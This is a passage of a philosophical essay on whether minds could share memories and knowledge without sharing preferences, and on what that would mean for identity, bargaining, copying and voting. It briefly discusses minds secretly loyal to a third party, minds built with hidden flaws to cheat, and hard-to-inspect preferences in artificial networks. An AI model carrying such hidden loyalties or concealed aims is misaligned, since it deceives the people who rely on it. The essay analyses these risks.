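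The test does not work for knowledge of what an experience is like. If Lewis is right, no lesson can teach this knowledge, so any preference change it caused would count as leakage, even if the doctor had finally understood something important. The examiners could count having the experience as an ordinary means of learning, but then the test would be too lenient. Someone who takes an addictive drug learns what it is like and may also come to crave it. If a copied memory of the drug produced the same craving, the recipient would pass, even though the craving was not a response to any reason.

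Ordinary learning can also change people's core preferences without giving them reasons for the change. The philosopher Jennifer Morton argues that students may enter elite universities with no wish to protect the elite and leave as members with an interest in protecting it. If the doctor had spent thirty years learning surgery among ambitious colleagues, he might have become ambitious just from their company. A transfer that gave him the same ambition overnight would then pass the test.

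Imported facts may not have caused a change in the recipient's preferences, even if they would have been enough to cause it. The chef's love of liver could transfer to the woman along with the recipe, even if the recipe alone would have persuaded her to order it. A better test for derived preferences is to remove the belief and see whether the preference disappears too, but this does not work for core preferences.

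Asking the doctor whether he approves of the change would not settle the question either. Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will make him lose his ideals, so he tells his wife to regard their loss as the end of him. The rich man he becomes might be satisfied with his new views, just as a doctor who gained ambition along with the imported knowledge might be glad to be ambitious.

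### Memories shared in order to persuade

Sotala and Valpola imagine people who make their memories freely available. An altruistic donor wants others to learn, while another wants to promote an ideology "by more effectively communicating his reasons for believing in it". The second donor need not copy any preference, because he expects recipients to find his memories persuasive.

A donor who shares memories to persuade people may still give them good reasons to change their minds. For example, someone who remembers going hungry under a cruel landlord may help others see why land reform matters. Sotala and Valpola worry about minds that carry false information into a group, but a donor can also mislead people with accurate memories by choosing which ones to share.

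Suppose the recipient is unsure whether a collective farm was a good place, where four days in five went well, or a bad one, where only one day in five did. The donor lived there for years and shares ten memories of good days. Each good day is four times as likely on the good farm as on the bad one, so if the ten days had been picked independently at random, they would favour the good farm by more than a million to one (4¹⁰). But the donor could have found ten good days on either kind of farm. If he was always going to share only good ones, the memories give the recipient no evidence about which kind it was.

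Readers of a pamphlet know that its author has picked the examples. Someone who remembers the ten days as vividly as his own life may forget to allow for this, because people do not usually suspect that their own memories were selected to persuade them. Comparing him with someone who learned the same facts by reading does not settle the matter, because his conversion would pass the test if the reader were trusting enough to be misled in the same way and fail if the reader were wary.

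It would be more useful to ask whether his new view would survive if he received the rest of the donor's memories of the farm and learned how the donor had chosen the first ten. He would need to do this early, because once he cared about the collective farm for its own sake, the bad days might look like sacrifices worth making. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a change in core beliefs can alter a person's whole way of life, and that people can lose the ability to see things as they did before.

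Even if a repository required donors to supply every memory they have of a subject, a donor who believed in the subject and spent years noticing what went well might have few memories of what went badly.

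## Whether individuals remain the units of a shared mind

If memories circulated through repositories, many minds could come to remember the same childhoods, operations and harvests. Sotala and Valpola compare such minds to bacteria, which pass genes to one another and accept any gene that helps them survive and multiply. A mind that refused other people's memories in order to stay itself would miss out on useful knowledge. If a person is their memories, some donors might even seek immortality by giving away copies of theirs.

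Biologists can still count individual bacteria no matter how many genes the cells have swapped, because each cell has a membrane. It is less clear what would separate minds that all had the same memories.

### From shared knowledge to preferences

Sotala and Valpola suggest that preferences would separate them. Their argument has four steps:

1. Minds come to share nearly all the knowledge and memories that they can share.
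2. Their core preferences do not travel with that knowledge.
3. What tells these minds apart is therefore what they want.
4. So it makes most sense to describe their world in terms of core preferences and the assets behind each one, and to treat minds as carriers of preferences.

Suppose ten minds know all the same things, but six want above all to protect forests and four want to build cathedrals. If one of the six gave its money to another of the six, the money would be spent the same way. Someone predicting the future of the forests would need to know how much the six own in total, but not which of them owns it. Because the six are interchangeable, it may be simpler to talk about the preference for forests and the total funds of the minds that share it.

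Two conservationists who want exactly the same thing are not interchangeable today, because one may understand beetles and the other tax law. Sotala and Valpola accept that people could already be described as carriers of preferences, but they think it still clearly makes sense to talk about particular humans, who have their own personalities and memories. Their claim is about the most useful way to describe a future world, and that world could still contain minds.

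Adding up the assets behind each preference is harder when a mind wants more than one thing. Suppose three minds own 100 units of money each. One wants forests and cathedrals, another wants cathedrals and music, and the third wants music and forests. If each divides its money equally, there is 100 behind every cause. But if the two that want forests care about little else, there is nearly 200 behind forests. The total for each preference therefore depends on how each mind weighs its wants, so the accounts still have to include individual minds. This difficulty would be smallest if each mind had a single overriding goal, which few humans have.

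### Four ways it could turn out

The second step of the argument concerns whether selective transfer is possible. Sotala and Valpola say their scenario's plausibility depends on how far minds can share knowledge without sharing preferences. The table shows what would happen to individuals under each combination.

| | Core preferences stay behind | Core preferences travel |
|---|---|---|
| Minds share little knowledge | Individuals differ in what they know and in what they want, as people do now | Individuals differ mainly in what they know, like specialists on a devoted team |
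| Minds share nearly all knowledge | Individuals differ mainly in what they want, so preferences may be the better units | Neither knowledge nor wants tell individuals apart |

Preferences can spread without much knowledge spreading with them. The language models that came to favour owls had learned nothing about owls, and an advertiser can make thousands of people want the same watch without telling them anything about it. If core preferences spread this way on a large scale, people would still need one another as individuals, because each would know things that the rest did not.

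If minds shared nearly all their knowledge and their preferences travelled with it, few differences in preference would remain. A surgeon and a country doctor, for example, would both be fairly ambitious and fairly fond of their neighbours. Telling them apart would require something else, such as their bodies or locations.

A real transfer might fall between these cases and carry over a small part of a preference, and these small leaks could add up. Suppose the surgeon's ambition measures 10 and the doctor's 0, and that whenever they exchange memories, each moves towards the other by 5% of the gap between them. The gap then shrinks by a tenth each time, and after 20 exchanges it is 10 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1.2. With 1% leakage, it takes about 100 exchanges to shrink the gap to 1.3. Minds that shared almost everything would exchange memories constantly, so Sotala and Valpola's scenario needs either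 a transfer that hardly leaks or something that keeps renewing each mind's own preferences, as the doctor's daily life among his neighbours might renew his.

### Other ways to tell minds apart

Even if selective transfer works perfectly, the minds may differ in more than their preferences. Parfit defended the view that someone today is the same person as someone in the past if enough psychological connections link them in overlapping chains, and nobody else has an equal claim to be that past person. These connections include memories, lasting desires and intentions.

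Suppose the doctor received every memory the surgeon has. His memories would link him to two past people, but his desires, intentions and character would link him only to the doctor of the day before. So this view gives Sotala and Valpola some support, because preferences matter more for telling people apart when everyone has the same memories. But preferences would not be the only difference, since another doctor with the same core preferences would not have promised to visit a particular farmer on Tuesday.

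Full merger is harder to classify. Sotala and Valpola imagine Albert and Bob coalescing into a mind they call Albob. On some versions of the psychological view, Albob is both men if he has both sets of memories or if both trains of thought continue in him. Other versions allow him to be at most one of them. Since neither man has the better claim, Albob may then be a new person, in which case Albert and Bob no longer exist. Albob may well feel that he is both, because he remembers doing what each of them did. If Albert had signed a contract, a court would have to decide whether Albob was bound by it, and could not base that decision on what Albob wants.

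Whether someone has survived can also depend on whether we judge by memory or by preference. In Parfit's example, a young Russian signs a document giving his land to the peasants, which only his wife can revoke, and tells her to regard the loss of his ideals as the end of him. If he is right about himself, the rich man who later asks her to revoke it is somebody else, although he remembers signing it. Beck, in *Going Narrative*, sets out Schechtman's argument that this case reveals two standards, continuity of consciousness and continuity of personality, and that no single criterion can satisfy both. A selective transfer would deliberately separate the two, since the doctor would seem to remember the surgeon's life from the inside but would have none of her aims.

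Beck thinks the Russian's story is too weak to show that losing one's ideals means ceasing to exist. Parfit called the Russian's way of talking "understandable and natural", but did not say that the Russian's wife had to accept it. Beck's view seems right, because a man can care about his ideals more than anything and still be the same man after losing them.

Schechtman also argues that some traits, such as the Russian's distrust of the people who control the means of production, depend on memories of one's own life. If so, taking in memories of thousands of other lives might change a mind's own commitments, even if none of the donors' preferences were transferred.

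Other philosophers start from action. Christine Korsgaard argues that people have to treat themselves as unified because each has only one body to act with and must settle conflicts among their desires before using it. For Carol Rovane, a person is whatever can deliberate and act from a single point of view, so a group could be one person, and one human being could in principle be several. On Rovane's view, the six minds that want to protect forests could become a single person, but only if they also planned and acted together. Wanting the same thing would not be enough, since two strangers who both hope to save a wood may each leave it to the other to buy it.

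Minds may also differ in what they feel. Two minds could have all the same knowledge and preferences while only one had a toothache. A record of their preferences alone could show that both dislike toothaches, but not who was in pain or how many were.

The third step of the argument is therefore open to doubt. Six minds with the same preference aren't necessarily one mind, just as two new coins from the same mint are still two coins even if no one can tell them apart. A dentist, for example, would still need to treat the six as separate patients. Preferences may nevertheless be the most informative difference between minds that share their knowledge, and an economist might predict a great deal by tracking them.

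### Which changes make someone a different person

In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) report five online studies in which American participants judged moral traits to matter more to who someone is than other mental traits, including memory and desires.

One study told 148 people about Jim, an accountant who needs part of his brain replaced after a car crash. In different versions of the story, he wakes up unchanged, unable to recognise objects, without his memories, without any desires, or without a conscience. Participants rated whether he was still Jim, from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 3.7 when he had lost his memories, 3.7 when he had lost all his desires, and 4.8 when he could no longer tell right from wrong or be moved by suffering.

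In another study, 209 people imagined pills that each removed one trait and rated, from 0% to 100%, how much each pill would change the person. Another 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated how much various changes would alter the friend's true self. The table gives the average rating for each kind of trait both studies covered.

| Kind of trait | Removed by a pill (%) | Changed over forty years (%) |
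|---|---|---|
| Morality | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Personality | 51.8 | 45.3 |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4 | 31.1 |
| Memory | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Perception | 37.7 | 29.7 |

These results support only part of what Sotala and Valpola's argument requires. The researchers classed desires with moral content as morality, so a core preference such as wanting other people not to suffer would probably rank above memory. But other desires ranked no higher than memory in the study with the pills, and lower in the study with the friend. Wanting to be a doctor scored 35.5%, well below the 53.4% for cherished memories of time with one's parents.

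The surgeon's ambition would not rank high either. When 118 people chose whether a moral trait or some other trait was more likely to survive reincarnation, they picked honesty in 89% of the trials where it appeared and ambition in 33%. If the ambition leaked into the doctor but left him honest and kind, his neighbours might still think of him as the same man. His new skill would hardly trouble them. In the study with the pills, knowing how to play the piano scored 29.5% and knowing how to ride a bicycle scored 20.4%, the lowest of the listed memories. Both figures are for losing a skill, though, and people may judge gaining one differently.

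Strohminger and Nichols also found that people do not seem to care most about the traits that set someone apart. Nearly everybody has some empathy, yet losing it mattered far more to people than losing a taste in music. In the study of the old friend, people thought that rarer kinds of change affected the true self less. These results count against inferring that if minds differ only in their preferences, their preferences are who they are, at least as a description of how people think.

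Strohminger and Nichols (2015) found similar results for real illness when they surveyed 248 relatives and friends of people with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often makes people dishonest or callous, Alzheimer's disease mainly affects memory and thinking, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly affects movement. Respondents rated whether the patient was still the same person underneath on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 4.22 for ALS. The three diseases disrupted daily life about equally.

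Moral change was by far the best predictor of whether a patient seemed like a different person. For each standard deviation of moral change, perceived identity changed by 0.73 of a standard deviation, after allowing for other symptoms. Memory loss had no measurable effect of its own. The same relatives rated both the patient's morals and identity, so their distress about the illness could have pushed both ratings in the same direction.

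All of these people were judging somebody else. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that memories and preferences may matter more when people judge themselves. A woman who lost her memories might feel adrift in a way her friends would not notice.

### Wanting something for oneself

Wanting to save a forest is a convenient example because saving it satisfies everyone who wants it saved. The surgeon's ambition is different because she wants people to admire *her*. If that ambition leaked into the doctor unchanged, he would want people to admire him, not her, and the two might apply for the same post.

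Sotala and Valpola expect some minds to refuse to merge for fear of losing their identities. Two such minds would both express their wish as "that I survive", but different events would satisfy them, because one could survive without the other.

In 1979 the philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that the bag was his own. He had known all along that some shopper was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the bag only when he learned that he was that shopper. No further description of the shopper would have made him do so unless he recognised himself in it.

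David Lewis took this further in the same year by imagining two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which god he is. Lewis concluded that beliefs and desires are attitudes towards properties that a thinker might have. The surgeon wants to have the property of being admired. Someone who wants forests saved wants to have the property of living in a world where they are saved, and everyone in such a world has that property.

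Minds that shared all their describable knowledge would still differ in something they know, because each would need to know which mind it was. A doctor, for example, has to know that he is the one with a bleeding man in front of him. Preferences would therefore not be the only difference left between the minds. Sotala and Valpola allow for this by speaking only of the knowledge that minds can share.

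It also means that minds with the same preference may not be interchangeable. If one lover of forests gives money to another, the money still goes to forests. But if the surgeon gives her money to an equally ambitious doctor, he spends it on his own reputation instead of hers. Their ambitions are for different people, so telling them apart requires mentioning individuals.

One way around this is to want something for a named person. Any number of minds could want Albert to survive and work together toward that. Sotala and Valpola describe a mind that would be content if at least one copy of its original identity survived. A copy of such a mind might happily merge with others, knowing that the original was safe elsewhere. But minds that cooperated to help Albert survive would have to agree on what counts as Albert, so they would still need the idea of an individual.

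Shared memories might also change whom a first-person preference is about. Suppose a woman wants the children she remembers raising to do well, and then receives a stranger's memories of bringing up a son. Taken literally, her preference now covers the boy, although nobody copied the stranger's love for him. If she keeps track of whose memories are whose, as Jane did with Paul's memories of Venice, her concern can stay with her own children. That would be harder with the memories of ten thousand parents, especially if they were unlabelled. Widespread memory sharing could therefore make it unclear whom first-person preferences are about, which would strengthen the argument for treating preferences as units.

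### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

Sotala and Valpola imagine connecting people's brains with an implant. No two people have been connected this way, but Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in Canada in 2006 and conjoined at the head, may have a natural connection. Their neurosurgeon believes a thin bridge of tissue links Krista's thalamus to Tatiana's. The thalamus relays most of what the senses pick up to the rest of the brain.

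*Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (Dominus, 2011) describes the journalist's five days with the twins Krista and Tatiana and their family when the girls were four. When Krista gulped down some juice, Tatiana put a hand below her breastbone and said "Whoa". Sometimes one girl could name a toy only her sister could see. When a neurologist gave Tatiana a stuffed turkey, out of Krista's sight, and asked Krista what it was, she answered "Robin?"

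The evidence is thin. When the girls were two, the neurosurgeon covered one girl's eyes, flashed a strobe light at the other, and recorded a response at the back of the first girl's head. The test worked in both directions, but nobody published the results, and such recordings locate brain activity poorly. When Dominus wrote, nobody had done controlled studies, and a neuroscientist who commented on the case suggested that the girls might be reading each other's tiny movements. Nine years later, *A case of shared consciousness* (Cochrane, 2020) still had no thorough first-hand scientific report to draw on and relied mainly on newspaper articles and television documentaries, which tend to select striking moments.

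Cochrane proposes a simple test of the twins' claim that they talk to each other in their heads. They could silently agree on a number between one and a thousand and say it aloud at the same moment. Two people choosing at random would match about once in a thousand tries.

The twins' tastes appear to differ even when they taste the same food. According to Dominus, Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana does not, and Tatiana once tried to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it. In Maclean's, a Canadian magazine, Krista says that she eats pickles with ketchup, and Tatiana almost gags when Krista bites into a pickle. Cochrane instead says that Tatiana enjoys the ketchup and Krista objects. Krista's own words make the version in Maclean's more likely, but much of this evidence is anecdotal.

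The science writer Sam Kean told KERA News that the girls' different responses to the same experience are evidence that they are individual people. Different responses are reasonable evidence of this, but they would not work as a definition. A smoker who craves a cigarette and hates the smell is one person with two responses, and the girls would still be two people if Tatiana grew to love ketchup.

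The way the twins act is better evidence. One can sleep while the other is awake, and each calls herself "I". They cannot go anywhere separately, so they have to settle where to go, much as Korsgaard says a person must settle conflicts among her own desires. Their mother thinks they have a private way of deciding whose turn it is. But taking turns requires two agents, so having to move together has not made them a single agent.

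Cochrane cites a documentary which reported that brain scans showed Tatiana's brain processing signals for one of Krista's arms, and Krista's brain processing signals for one of Tatiana's legs. Each girl also seems able to move all four of her own limbs, so both girls may control that arm and that leg. Counting people by the bodies they control would therefore not give a clear boundary between them.

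Cochrane mainly asks whether the twins ever have the same experience or only two similar ones. He argues that they probably share some pains. Neuroscientists have found no single place in the brain where everything becomes conscious, so he infers that each part of an experience is located where the brain processes it. The brain processes important parts of a pain in the thalamus and at earlier stages. When something hurts Krista's arm, her brain does this processing before anything crosses to Tatiana's. Both girls then draw on the same processing, so they share that part of the pain.

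Critics could reply that processing in the thalamus becomes conscious only when it interacts with other brain areas, and that each girl has her own set of those areas. Cochrane answers that whatever makes a pain conscious need not be in the same place as the pain. Even so, one piece of processing might give rise to two pains, one for each girl. He concedes that no practical test could settle the matter, because the twins would say and do the same things whether they shared one experience or each had a matching copy.

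If he is right, counting streams of consciousness may not give a whole number of individuals either. The twins would have two overlapping sets of experiences. Cochrane compares this to two listeners who share a single experience of the note D, while one hears it with an F sharp, as part of a major third, and the other with an F natural, as part of a minor third. The girls could likewise share the flavour of ketchup while one liked it and the other did not. That would be a small natural example of content passing between brains without a preference passing too. But if each girl has her own experience, the ketchup may taste different to Tatiana.

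The twins are also a limited guide to selective transfer because they seem to share only sensations as they happen. Nobody has shown that one can recall what only the other has learned, so they are not an example of minds that share nearly all their knowledge. Their brains have also been adapting to the bridge since before birth, which the surgeon's and the doctor's brains could not do.

Feelings may cross as well. The twins' mother says that when one girl gets angry the other does too, and that she has never seen one happy without the other. But Dominus saw them disagree over dinner at a hotel. When Krista bit into a chicken finger, Tatiana cried that it was "too yucky". Krista insisted that it was yummy and tried to push the food into her sister's mouth, and before long they were both in tears. If moods do spread between them, years of sharing disgust and delight had still not given them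 the same tastes. Yet Krista could not eat the food she liked without making Tatiana taste it.

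## How holders of different preferences would bargain, compete and be counted

Minds that shared their knowledge but kept their own preferences would still quarrel, as Krista and Tatiana Hogan did over a chicken finger they both tasted. Suppose the six minds that want forests and the four that want cathedrals own a valley together. Each knows everything the others know about trees, stone and the valley, but they still have to decide what to do with the land.

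### Agreeing about the facts

Human owners would probably argue about facts as well as aims, such as whether anyone would visit a cathedral there. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that two rational people with the same priors (the probabilities they would assign before seeing any evidence) cannot disagree about the probability of an event if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on.

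Aumann's example is a coin with an unknown bias. Two people start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each sees one toss. The one who sees heads gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of being heads, and the one who sees tails gives it 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, agreement takes longer, because someone who has seen three heads in four tosses will also say 2/3. But they will eventually agree if they keep exchanging their revised numbers.

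The proof relies on averaging. If it is common knowledge that the first person's probability is 2/3, then it must be 2/3 in every possibility that common knowledge leaves open, whatever that person has seen. The average over those possibilities is therefore also 2/3. The second person's probability must equal the same average, so the two cannot differ.

Minds with the same priors and the same memories would agree without needing Aumann's agreement theorem. The theorem matters more for minds that keep some memories private, since they could reach agreement by exchanging only probabilities. However, sharing memories may not give minds the same priors. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. But Aumann notes that people who respect each other's opinions often still disagree, perhaps because each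 suspects the other of bias. In the kind of copying that Sotala and Valpola describe, the recipient keeps its own ways of thinking, which might include its priors.

### A ranking for the whole group

Harsanyi also proved a theorem about how a group should rank options when its members agree on the odds. Greaves sets out its three conditions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Each member ranks gambles by expected utility, the group does too, and the group respects unanimity. Respecting unanimity means that if every member finds one option at least as good as another, so does the group, and if some member also finds it better, the group ranks it higher. When these conditions hold, the group must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

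The dispute over the valley shows why rules other than a weighted sum fail. Suppose the forest minds value a wooded valley at 1, a valley built over with cathedrals at 0, and a divided valley at 0.4, because half a forest is too small for wolves. The cathedral minds value the two extremes the other way round and also value a divided valley at 0.4. If the group ranks division above both extremes because it seems fairest, expected utility theory requires it to rank division above a coin toss between them too. But the coin toss is worth 0.5 to every member, so the group would be overruling all ten of them. A weighted sum avoids this by giving the whole valley to whichever side has more weight. Critics who think equality matters in itself would rather give up the condition that the group must follow its members' unanimous preferences.

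### Agreements that depend on a mistake

Harsanyi's result no longer holds when members also disagree about probabilities. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied groups that combine members' beliefs separately from their values. They proved that if such a group adopts any belief that all its members share, and never chooses an option when another would be better for some members and worse for none, then the group's beliefs must always match those of one particular member.

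*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) uses a duel to show how two people can agree on a choice only because their beliefs conflict. Suppose two men each value winning at 1, losing at −2 and not fighting at 0. (In the original example losing is worse still.) Each is 85% sure that he will win, so the duel is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55 to him, and both want to fight. If they shared their knowledge and agreed that each had a 50% chance, the duel would be worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 to each, and neither would want to fight.

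No shared belief could make both men want this duel, because each needs more than a two-in-three chance of winning and their chances must add up to one. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) turns this into a general test: a unanimous preference counts as a reason to act only if there is some belief that everyone could share and that would still give each person that preference. An exchange of timber for stone between a cathedral mind and a forest mind can pass the test, because it depends on their different tastes, which cannot be mistaken.

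The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called agreements like the duel spurious. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), he describes a poor country where everyone wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some would welcome the end of the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring it about. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. If these people shared their knowledge, they would agree about what the bridge would do but no longer about whether to build it, so sharing knowledge would start some fights as well as prevent others.

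Mongin also shows that averaging people's opinions is a poor substitute for pooling what they know. Two people each draw a ball from an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, putting it back afterwards, and each sees only their own. Someone who draws a white ball will think the other person probably drew a black one, so the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. If both say the number is probably odd, an observer who averages their opinions will conclude the same. But each would say this only after drawing a white ball, so both drew white and the number is two, which is even.

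Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid the impossibility by requiring the group to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. The group's utilities and probabilities can then be weighted combinations of those of its members. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that even this weaker rule can commit a group to a choice that all its members would reject after pooling their private information. Minds that had already pooled all their information would not have this problem.

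Disagreement about facts also affects how much weight a joint agent should give each person's preferences. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, neither of whom has seen it. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 each would get from halving it. Critch and Russell prove that the best joint policies for people with different beliefs work somewhat like this bet, giving more weight over time to the preferences of whoever predicted better.

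If Alice and Bob shared a belief about the colour, the bet would be worth 15 or less to at least one of them, and that person would rather halve the cake. With shared beliefs, Critch and Russell's result reduces to Harsanyi's, and the weights stay fixed. If minds with common knowledge built a joint agent, each would therefore have to keep the weight it accepted at the start.

### What the weights should be

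Harsanyi's theorem does not determine what the weights should be, and the weights are meaningless until the members' utilities are on a common scale. Multiplying one mind's utilities by ten changes none of its choices but makes that mind count ten times as much in the sum.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss two ways to set the weights. The first is to scale utilities so that every mind has an equal say. But then a thermostat, if it counts as having preferences, might get as much say as a person, and how strongly anyone feels would make no difference. Powerful minds might also refuse to take part if they could do better alone. The second is to set the weights by bargaining power. Powerful minds would accept that, but Shulman and Bostrom say it comes close to "might makes right" and offers no guidance to anyone who wants to help the weak.

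Sharing knowledge would not settle this dispute, since two minds can agree on every consequence of a weighting and still each want more weight. How bitterly they argue may depend on how good the compromise is. When dividing the valley was worth only 0.4 to each side, a side with 51% of the weight took everything. If dividing it were worth 0.7 to each, the group would divide it whenever the forest minds had between 30% and 70% of the weight, so the exact figure would matter much less.

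### Merger as a trade

Minds could also settle their differences by merging. Sotala and Valpola describe this as a trade in which each mind agrees to pursue the other's core preferences if the other does the same. Allies can break a promise once they have what they want, but after a merger no separate party remains to break it. Merging would also remove the temptation to leave the work to others, a common problem in large groups whose members have their own aims.

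They give the example of a mind that wants to protect Finland's economic interests. It might merge with one that wants to protect Sweden's, because the countries are neighbours with similar cultures and serving both is fairly easy. It would have to think harder about merging with a mind devoted to Uganda's interests. In terms of the valley, suppose a joint policy gives Finland and Sweden each 0.9 of what the country would get if the merged mind served it alone, but gives Finland and Uganda only 0.6 each. The first merged mind would choose the joint policy if its weight on Finland were anywhere between 10% and 90%, and the second only if that weight were between 40% and 60%.

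The trade is safe from betrayal only after the merger. Before the merger, either side can lie or be mistaken about what it wants, and Sotala and Valpola expect some minds to be built with hidden flaws in order to cheat. Selective transfer could make cheating easier. Engineers who could leave preferences out of a copy could also offer Finland a "Swedish" mind that has all of Sweden's knowledge but is secretly loyal to someone else. Each side would need to inspect the other's preferences, which is difficult even in artificial networks, where researchers can read every weight.

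Sotala and Valpola expect some merged minds to want to split when their aims turn out to conflict, but they leave open whether a merged mind could split safely. If it could, each part might keep the other's secrets but not its preferences. Selective transfer also removes one reason to merge, because two minds could exchange knowledge and sign a treaty instead, though they would then depend on courts or threats to enforce it.

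### Which preferences would spread

Even a fair bargain might not last if one side kept gaining members. Sotala and Valpola suggest that the details of core preferences may determine which ones win in the long run. They expect open-ended preferences to do better than narrow ones. A mind that only wants to make as many copies of itself as possible has more options than one that has to protect a particular landmark.

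This kind of selection is slow among humans. A highly paid lawyer may have no children while someone on the minimum wage has three, and children often reject their parents' preferences. A rich upload could rent computers and make adult copies of itself that share its preferences from the start. The economist Robin Hanson speculated in 1994 that copies of a single upload might come to do much of the work in a profession such as contract law. Sotala and Valpola add that an upload could achieve this by being a tenth of a percent better than the next candidate, if it let employers copy it without limit. Carl Shulman noted in 2010 that uploads willing to be experimented on and deleted could help solve many technical problems. Minds that agreed to this might gain a large advantage over those that refused.

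Selective transfer would change which preferences spread. In Hanson's scenario, the best lawyer's love of opera would spread through the profession because it came with the lawyer's skill. If employers could copy the skill alone into other minds, the love of opera would not spread with it. But if all minds had the same skills, differences in how much they wanted to copy themselves would have more influence on which preferences spread.

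The size of the replicators' advantage depends on how much the other minds' preference costs. Suppose each group begins with 100 copies and the replicators double their number every round. If the others spend a tenth of their earnings on landmarks, they grow by 90% a round, and after ninety rounds the replicators outnumber them by about 100 to 1. But if they need only a fixed sum each round to guard one landmark, enough to pay for 10 copies, the replicators never get more than about 11% ahead. Sotala and Valpola's landmark is therefore a weak example of a preference that causes its holders to be outnumbered. Minds would fall much further behind if the cost of their preference grew with their wealth, as it would if they wanted to give a tenth of every income to charity.

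A mind devoted to a landmark may also copy itself to protect the landmark. It would then behave much like a replicator until the landmark was safe.

Minds with narrow preferences could also band together. Finland's and Sweden's defenders would have more resources if they merged into one mind, and could agree with others to limit copying. Governments could also limit copying by law. Bostrom discussed such restrictions in 2004, and he and Shulman later suggested setting quotas or requiring anyone who makes a new mind to post a bond for its upkeep. Sotala and Valpola doubt that laws would stop minds from merging if merging brought great advantages and was hard to detect. Large-scale copying might be easier to police because it needs a lot of hardware.

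A mind that wants to be the only one of its kind will not copy itself, however rich it becomes. Preferences like this would become relatively rare if copying were common, but they need not disappear, because a mind that holds them could live on its savings for as long as others respected its property. Preferences can also spread without copying, since a donor can persuade others to adopt its preferences by sharing well-chosen memories.

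### Consent, theft and secrets

Anyone who wanted to copy the surgeon's skill would presumably need her permission, but it is less clear what she would be permitting. The country doctor's copy could itself be copied, and her skill might end up in a thousand minds she had never heard of, including some she would not have trusted to operate. Sotala and Valpola ask under what conditions a mind can consent to a merger, and whether forcing one on somebody would be equivalent to murder. Stealing a copy of the surgeon's memories would not kill her or make her forget anything, but she would lose control over who knew them, and perhaps lose her living if patients no longer needed to come to her.

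The doctor cannot give permission on behalf of the other people in her memories. A neighbour may have told her about an illness that he has kept from everyone else in the village. Sotala and Valpola point out that someone willing to reveal their own secrets may still refuse to merge minds to avoid betraying another person's trust. If enemies could extract everything a mind knows, people would also have to consider whether anyone they confided in might be kidnapped.

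Leaving the surgeon's preferences behind could make this worse. She keeps her patients' secrets partly because she wants to keep her word, and the transfer would copy the secrets without that wish. The doctor has his own habit of discretion, but a thief or an advertiser might not.

Engineers could also combine the surgeon's skill with a wish to operate all day without pay, creating a mind that would sincerely consent to those conditions. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with genetically designing children to hold certain values, which many people find objectionable. They reply that a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default to respect. They add that a digital mind could perhaps be free of the inner conflict that such a child might feel. The first reply seems weaker when the new mind comes from a particular person, because the surgeon's own preferences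 are an obvious default and the engineers would have removed them on purpose.

Contracts raise similar problems, because a merged mind might sign one and then split in two. Sotala and Valpola compare this with dissociative identity disorder, in which a person seems to have several personalities and it is not entirely clear whether a contract made by one should bind the others. Courts could borrow from company law and make both halves pay any debts. Promises to do something in person are harder. If the merged mind promised to operate on a farmer and both halves have the skill, the farmer might accept either one, but if he had chosen the surgeon because she cared about his case, he would want the half that still did.

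### Counting minds, experiences and preferences

If the ten owners of the valley decided by vote, they would first have to agree on how to count votes. Suppose one of the four cathedral minds makes five copies of itself, and one of the six forest minds learns to run five separate streams of conscious thought at once, which Sotala and Valpola think an exocortex might allow. The result would then depend on whether each copy and each stream gets its own vote.

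| What gets a vote | Votes for forests | Votes for cathedrals |
|---|---|---|
| Each mind | 6 | 9 |
| Each original mind, which shares its vote with its copies | 6 | 4 |
| Each stream of experience | 10 | 9 |
| Each preference | 1 | 1 |

If every mind had a vote, anyone who could afford enough copies of themselves could win elections. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, they would change their constitutions to prevent this, for instance by making people share their voting power with their copies. This rule works well when the copies are new, but it seems less fair forty years later, when one of five copies may have a family and opinions of its own and still have only a sixth of a vote.

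If preferences are treated as the units, each might get one vote. A preference with one holder would then count as much as a preference with a million, and splitting a preference for forests into preferences for pine forests and oak forests would double its votes. Weighting preferences by the assets behind them would avoid both problems but give the rich more say. Even if preferences are the best units for predicting what happens to the valley, they may be poor units for deciding who should have a say in it.

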